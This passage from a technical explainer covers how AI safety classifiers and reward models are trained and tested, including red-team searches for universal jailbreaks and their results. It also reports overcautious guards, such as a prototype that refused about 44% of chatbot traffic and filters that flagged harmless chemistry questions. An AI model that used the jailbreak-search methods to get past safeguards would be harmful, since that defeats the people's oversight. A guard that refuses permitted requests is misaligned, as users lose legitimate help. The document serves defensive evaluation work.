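3. Translate and paraphrase the examples, and disguise some of them with known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.
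4. Add a pool of ordinary harmless text, train one classifier for prompts and another for responses, and set the thresholds on separate conversations.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and paid out $95,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic to Anthropic's chatbot.

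A later version, trained on the chemical-weapons rules, blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement describes as not statistically significant. It also raised compute by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty eventually found one universal jailbreak.

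The list of allowed topics was as important as the list of forbidden ones. Adding data written from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained ordinary harmless text. Harmless examples help catch attacks because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and a high threshold lets attacks through.

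The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, still learns from synthetic data. The main changes are in how the classifiers work together. A linear probe on the chatbot's activations checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and response together. These are the results for the versions they built along the way, where a serious failure is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

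| System | Compute, relative to first generation | Serious failures found | Attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and response | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

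The reduction in compute is large and clear. Anthropic puts the overhead at about 1% of what the chatbot uses, down from 23.7%. The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own first-generation system refused only 0.073%. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, chance would produce a split of failures at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The questions and the rewards for attackers also changed between tests.

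More synthetic data doesn't always help either. Training the probe on all the available examples worked no better than training it on about a quarter of them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the method to an openly available guard for prompts. Its rules cover 29 areas of harm and 17 of harmless conversation, divided into 2,940 subcategories, so even narrow kinds of harm get their own examples. Of its 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic, and 17% are everyday requests. The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, trained in eight hours on two graphics cards. Across seven benchmarks, it missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of safe ones.

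### Pairs that differ in one respect

HaloGuard's developers gave every harmful subcategory a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, to keep the guard from relying on alarming words. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about analyzing a fire investigation. Both contain the word "accelerant", so the word no longer predicts the label.

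A language model writes both prompts in a pair at once, which keeps their style similar. The developers also put each pair, with all its translations and variants, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that the guard isn't tested on near-copies of its training examples. The approach is sensible, but *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't compare the guard with one trained without the pairs, so the effect of the pairs is unknown.

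Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, made similar pairs of images:

1. Take an unsafe image and a written explanation of what makes it unsafe.
2. Have a language model write a short instruction for removing that feature and nothing else.
3. Give the image and the instruction to an image-editing model, and make several attempts.
4. Have another model answer about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. Discard the edit if any answer is wrong.
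5. Have people check the edits that remain.

They edited images only from unsafe to safe, because an unsafe image usually has one feature to remove, while there are countless ways to make a safe image unsafe. The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits and people rejected 23% of the rest, leaving about 22%. This produced 1,510 pairs in three days on four graphics cards, or about 11 minutes of graphics-card time per pair.

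These edits change an image's label, so they teach a classifier what to look for, whereas ordinary augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring, keeps the label and teaches the classifier what to ignore. Helbling and colleagues trained simple classifiers on frozen image features with 2 to 32 examples per class, and adding the edited images improved results on new, unedited images. Some of the gain may come simply from having more safe images.

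Every edited image in this data is safe, so if editing leaves faint traces, a classifier could also learn the shortcut that images with those traces are safe. Editing some unsafe images in ways that keep them unsafe would remove this shortcut. The counterfactual pairs for reward models had a similar flaw, because the response with the added attribute was always the rejected one.

### Searching for failures and retraining

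When attackers look for a guard's errors, neither past traffic nor a list of rules will show what they will find next. The developer has to search as an attacker would, and keep doing it:

1. Have people or language models look for harmful inputs that the guard misses.
2. Confirm that each one really gets harmful help from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on poor attacks can make a classifier worse.
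3. Write variants of each failure, and harmless inputs that resemble it.
4. Retrain on the old and new examples together, and set the threshold again.
5. Search the new version from scratch.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a weekly version of this loop, with four days for submitting attacks and three for retraining. Its developers remove near-duplicates and pay people according to the quality and novelty of their attacks. They have not yet published results on whether the guard improves from week to week.

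Failures become harder to find as retraining improves a classifier. Testers needed about 53,000 attempts to find each serious failure in Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. In the latest system, they found one failure in 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. One failure isn't much to retrain on, so developers increasingly depend on generated variants of the failures they find.

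Adding examples to a training set brings a more lasting improvement for a vision model than for a safety classifier, because an attacker can look for the classifier's remaining weaknesses. *SIMILAR* (2021), a method for choosing which images to label, gives the example of an object detector that misses bicycles at night. If the detector has ten such weaknesses, all equally common, enough labelled pictures of bicycles at night will permanently remove a tenth of these errors. If a safety classifier has ten weaknesses and the developer fixes nine, an attacker who finds the tenth still gets through just as often as before.

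Anthropic's first generation of classifiers held up well, but Cunningham and colleagues later found two new kinds of attack that got past it. More training examples could not have fully fixed the problem, because some responses are recognisable as harmful only in context, and the classifier that checked responses never saw the prompt. The researchers therefore had to change what it reads. Experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for one of the improved versions too, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

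Fixing a weak spot still helps, because it makes the next attack harder to find and stops people who copy an attack that someone else found. Speed matters a great deal for stopping copied attacks. If people use a shared jailbreak 100 times a day, fixing it after two days instead of 30 cuts the number of uses from 3,000 to 200.

This is the reason for rapid response, which Sharma and colleagues recommend alongside their classifiers. The developer watches for new attacks and updates the safeguards after seeing only a few examples. A language model can turn those examples into many variants for training. With a written constitution, the developer can also add a rule and generate new data from it. Sharma and colleagues adapted their classifiers this way during development, without collecting data by hand.

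Adversarial training of a reward model follows the same loop, with a policy doing the searching. The developer trains a policy hard against the current reward model, collects its highest-scoring responses, and has people or a stronger model pick out the bad ones. The bad ones become the rejected responses in new training pairs.

Over-optimisation is harmful in a finished product but useful for finding errors, because it makes rare flaws common. In the earlier example, 20 responses from the starting model had only a 2% chance of including an invented citation, but after training with a weak KL penalty almost every response had one. However, the judge must be able to recognise invented citations, and some of the new pairs should have a preferred response with real citations, to avoid the same overcorrection as with lists. After retraining, a different flaw may become common.

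### When added data make a model worse

Synthetic examples are often too easy. They tend to be grammatical, explicit and similar to one another, while real users write fragments and make typos. The sign of this problem is that a guard does very well on held-out synthetic examples but much worse on live traffic. HaloGuard's developers try to prevent this by having the language model imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of real prompts.

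Markov and colleagues measured how much synthetic and real data helped on OpenAI's own traffic. These are AUPRC scores as they added each kind of data to the training set:

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| And 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| And 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

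Synthetic data helped with hate, which many of the examples targeted, but hardly helped with self-harm. It made the classifier worse on graphic violence, whereas labelled traffic helped in every category. In another test, performance fell when synthetic examples were added without people checking the labels. Current language models write far more convincing text than the GPT-3 model used in this work, so synthetic data may help more today than these results suggest. Even so, TWGuard did about as well without its machine-written examples as with them.

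New harmful examples can also cause false alarms on harmless requests about the same subject. These are easy to miss in ordinary traffic, where such requests are rare. The classifiers that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26% of those in a much harder set. They also blocked an additional 3.4% of real users' conversations about chemistry. A test set of harmless questions from each forbidden field will reveal the problem. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, and in early experiments Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by expanding the allowed list to include topics that a previous version had wrongly refused.

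Languages can become misleading attributes in the same way. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts only, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Its developers now translate harmless prompts as well. On a multilingual test, the smaller model flags about 22% of safe prompts in English and 23% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but 69% in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones. The developers attribute the higher rates to the low share of harmful examples in the last two groups, 29% and 30%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean is lower still, at 25%. The published averages seem to be consistent only if each of the two worst groups contains a single language, probably Hindi and Thai, so the figures may not apply to related languages.

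New data can undo earlier gains. When HaloGuard's developers first added translations without a limit, harmless translated prompts grew to about two-thirds of the data, and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts in English. The developers then capped the number of examples in each non-English language and protected the original English examples from removal.

An average score can hide such a loss if the new version improves elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, which check whether a version that looks better overall has become vulnerable to a particular kind of attack. Developers can build these tests by saving every failure and keeping some variants of each out of training. They should then test each new version on the whole collection at the same false positive rate as the previous one, because raising the threshold can by itself bring back an old failure.

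## Testing a model whose failures are rare or sought

Re-running saved failures shows a developer whether old errors have come back, but not how common errors are in live use. Measuring that requires a random sample of live inputs, which must be large if the errors are rare.

### How many examples a claim needs

Suppose a guard makes no errors on $n$ independent examples. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

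$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a guard flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless messages, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 harmless examples without one false alarm. A clean result on 100 examples shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. Each error raises the number of examples needed:

| Errors seen | 95% upper bound | Examples needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
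|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The smallest test is also easy to fail. A guard with a true false positive rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 examples without an error. Using 10,500 examples and allowing five errors raises the guard's chance of passing to 57%. The tester should choose the number of examples in advance, because adding examples until the guard passes makes the bound too optimistic.

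The examples must also be independent. If 3,000 test messages consist of 30 paraphrases of each of 100 originals, and the guard treats paraphrases alike, the test is equivalent to about 100 independent examples and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

A classifier's threshold must be set on data other than the test data. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained a toxicity classifier on Llama 3.1 8B that missed none of 100 harmful test messages. But its threshold, 0.80, was the lowest score among those 100 messages, so it couldn't have missed any. In a larger set of 10,000 messages labelled harmful, they found some that scored below 0.1.

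Errors in the labels can also limit a test's accuracy. Ovalle and colleagues labelled data with a panel of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests. If 0.5% of the examples labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect guard will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%. A person should reread every example labelled harmless that the guard flags, which takes little time because there are few of them.

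### Enriching a test set and converting the results

If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 messages contains about three harmful ones, too few to measure recall. Testers therefore add harmful examples. This doesn't distort recall, which is computed only from harmful messages, or the false positive rate, which is computed only from harmless ones. Precision depends on the mix of the two, so testers have to recalculate it for the share of harmful messages in real traffic.

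The conversion is simplest in odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a message is harmful, multiplied by recall and divided by the false positive rate. The best classifier that Mishra and colleagues trained had 87.6% recall and 74.9% precision on a test set with 3.56% harmful responses, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. With those two rates held fixed, its precision would be:

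| Share of harmful cases | Precision |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 3.56% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 7.5% |

If 20% of the examples in an enriched test are harmful but only 0.1% are in real use, the odds that an example is harmful are about 250 times lower in use. A team that measured 95% precision on the enriched test would expect one false alarm in every 20 flags, but would get more than 18.

This works only if the added harmful examples resemble the live ones. To measure recall on real traffic, a tester can instead divide the traffic by score, label more messages where harm is likely, and weight the results back. Here is an invented example with a million messages, of which the guard flags the top 1%:

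| Part of traffic | Messages | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 248 |

Estimated recall is 900 out of 1,148, or 78%. However, the estimate of 248 missed messages comes from a single harmful message found in a sample of 4,000 unflagged ones. That result is compatible with about 6 to 1,380 harmful messages among all those not flagged, so the true recall could be between 39% and 99%. The tester needs to label more unflagged messages, since labelling more flagged ones wouldn't help. A second guard that makes different mistakes could help choose them, but the tester also needs a random sample to find harm that neither guard detects.

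Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same idea to measure how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the change, they count an answer that is 200 times as probable under the altered model as under the original as 1/200 of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method can still go wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original produces, since a few hundred samples may then include none.

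### Tests for a safety classifier, in order

Per-slice results come first because they take little effort to produce and are often enough on their own. Iris, the guard that Ovalle and colleagues built, caught more harmful requests than any of seven other models in 11 of 14 categories. On chemical weapons it caught 61.1%, against 65.6% for the best of the others. If that category had 100 test requests, the 95% interval around 61.1% would run from roughly 51% to 71%, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A tester would need about 1,800 requests per model to detect a gap this size reliably, or fewer by comparing the models' answers on the same requests. Comparing Iris with the best of seven rivals in each category also tends to overstate the rival's performance, because the highest score is partly due to chance.

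With 14 categories, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 95% intervals misses the true value. A tester who wants all 14 bounds to hold at the same time should replace 3/n with about 5.6/n for categories without errors.

Next comes the full precision-recall curve. Suppose retraining raises a guard's recall from 80% to 88% and its false positive rate from 1% to 2%. The tester should lower the old guard's threshold until it also flags 2% of harmless messages. If its recall is then 88% too, retraining achieved nothing that a new threshold wouldn't have. (On an enriched test set, the precision at every point of the curve needs the conversion above.)

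In the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, F1 scores were as misleading on responses as on requests. GLM-5.3-Flash had the second-highest F1 score on responses, but at the 5% limit it caught only 48.3% of the harmful ones, while the small guard Shieldstral caught 65.7%. Public benchmarks may no longer reveal such differences, because many models now score above 95% on several of them. Their labels also follow different policies, and two judge models agreed that about 16% of the labels conflicted with the policy Iris was trained on.

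After that, the tester should leave a slice out of training, such as one language, harm category or type of attack. The tester trains one guard without the slice and one with it, then compares their recall on that slice. If leaving it out lowers recall from 90% to 85%, the guard can probably detect kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in training. A fall to 20% suggests that it recognises only what it has seen. One slice is weak evidence, so the test is worth repeating with several.

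The last test is a search for failures, and its result is meaningless without the effort behind it. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions, with no attempt at disguise, to five chat models. They counted the questions that drew a harmful answer, first with one answer per question and then with 10,000:

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
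| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe when judged on one answer but very different when judged on 10,000. A report on a search for failures should therefore give the share of targets broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the hours and compute used. It should also state what the searchers could see (a verdict, a score or the model's weights) and what counted as success.

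When testers search for failures, the 3/n rule bounds only the success rate of the search method they used. If 10,000 independent attempts by one automated attacker all fail, that attacker's success rate on similar targets is probably below 0.03% per attempt. The result doesn't limit how often a person using a different method might succeed.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A clean test on 1,000 queries still leaves room for 300 failures in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from the same queries by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure:

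1. For each test query, estimate the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if it is tiny.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between $\psi$ and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one query in 100,000.

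Suppose the worst query in 100 causes a failure once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries. The failure probability has risen from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so its exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Under the method, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 100,000 would cause a failure about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which requires little compute, but a real harmful answer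 can take many forms.

The forecasts also help to decide how to spend a search budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the option that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

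All of this assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt. Someone who rewrites a request after each refusal is sending queries from a different distribution. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer can run an automated attacker and forecast what more of its attempts would achieve, but the forecast no longer applies once attackers change their method.

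### What a formal guarantee covers

A mathematical proof that a guard flags every harmful message would make sampling unnecessary. Nobody has a definition of "every harmful message" that such a proof could use. Kezins and colleagues replace it with a region in the space of features that feed the guard's final layer. They take the features of 10,000 harmful messages and draw a box around them, with limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ in each dimension. With final-layer weights $w_i$ and an offset $b$, the lowest logit anywhere in the box is

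$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b$$

If this corner of the box still scores above the threshold, every other point in the box does too. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time.

Every box failed for the classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, even when Kezins and colleagues used several smaller boxes per classifier. This is less serious than it sounds, because a single box around all 10,000 messages fails if the classifier misses even one of them, and running the classifier on those messages would also reveal the miss. The worst corner of a box also combines the extreme value of every feature, and there may be no text that produces that combination.

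They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful features and calculated the share that would score above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test messages instead of 6. These shares are estimates of recall that depend on the fitted distributions, so they don't guarantee what share of actual harmful messages a classifier will catch.

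Even a successful certificate would cover only the final layer and the chosen region. For Llama, the single box contained 23% of the harmful messages held out when it was built. An attacker would look for a harmful message whose features fall outside the region, and the proof doesn't make one harder to find. Certificates may help find weak spots, but they can't replace a search for failures.

### Reward models: from test pairs to a trained policy

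A reward model can do well on held-out pairs and still produce a bad policy, so a developer has to test both the reward model and the policy trained with it. Benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) test the reward model. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring some correct answers over others.

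The benchmark predicts best-of-$n$ selection well. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of choosing the best of 16 responses on seven other tasks. It predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, mainly because they were built from a different starting model than the policy. For example, some started from Llama Instruct, while the policy started from Tulu 3, a different fine-tuned version of Llama. Malik and colleagues therefore advise using a top reward model's recipe to train one from one's own base model, instead of downloading the top model.

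Later studies also found that a reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of how well reinforcement learning works. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasoning, reports a correlation of 0.37 on one benchmark, compared with 0.95 for a measure that also checks the reasoning. However, its reward models all had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-$n$ and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, both better than those of two rival benchmarks. Its correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked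 only six reward models, so few that even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

Accuracy seems useful for rejecting poor reward models but bad for choosing among decent ones, partly because some ranking errors are harmless in training. Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt score 3 on average, and the reward model gives a good response 1 and a worse one 2. The order is wrong, but training generally makes both less likely because both score below average. Shang and colleagues devised a version of accuracy that doesn't count such errors. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly.

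Accuracy also ignores the size of score differences. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but scores all responses nearly the same gives the policy little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the spread of scores among a policy's responses closely tracked the policy's improvement, and that accuracy alone might not track it.

For best-of-$n$, a developer can examine the responses that selection will pick. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 samples, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Its audit ranks many responses to each prompt by score and checks whether the top group is correct more often than average. If it isn't, a larger $n$ may do harm, and the developer should cap $n$.

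They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them in code generation. For three of those six reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave accuracy 8 to 17 points lower than picking at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy on the same responses was almost as good as the audit at identifying where a cap would help, so accuracy is more useful when a developer measures it on the policy's own responses. With only 32 responses per prompt, neither check can rule out a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores.

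Before a full training run, a developer can forecast how the policy will react to a changed reward model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and score them with the old and new reward models. The predicted change in a feature $f$, such as length or the number of lists, is

$$\Delta f \approx \kappa \cdot \text{average over prompts of } \text{Cov}(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

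where $\kappa$ depends on how long and how fast training runs. If half of the responses have a list and the new model scores lists one point lower, the covariance is −0.25. If only 2% have one, it is about −0.02, so the policy changes little at first. A feature that never occurs in the 3,200 samples has no forecast at all.

In 54 training runs with a small policy, the forecast was consistent across starting points for 20 changes, and it got the direction right for all of them. Wang and colleagues had excluded two of the eight edits, under a rule fixed in advance, because responses grew until many hit the length limit, but those are the two edits a developer would most want to be warned about.

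They also predicted how much each edit would widen the gap between the reward model's score and that of stronger judges. The predicted order closely matched the actual order for the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the order had reversed for the experimental edits, though not for three real upgrades. A developer who relies on a short trial run can therefore choose the wrong reward model. The developer should repeat the calculation with new samples during training, and the trial used to choose the reward model should run as long as the real training.

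The final comparison needs a judge that wasn't used to train the policy. Most of these experiments measured "true" quality with another reward model, which may have the same bias toward long or well-formatted answers. Blind comparisons by people are safer, and the number required is manageable: about 400 independent comparisons give a win rate to within 5 percentage points, and 2,400 give it to within 2.
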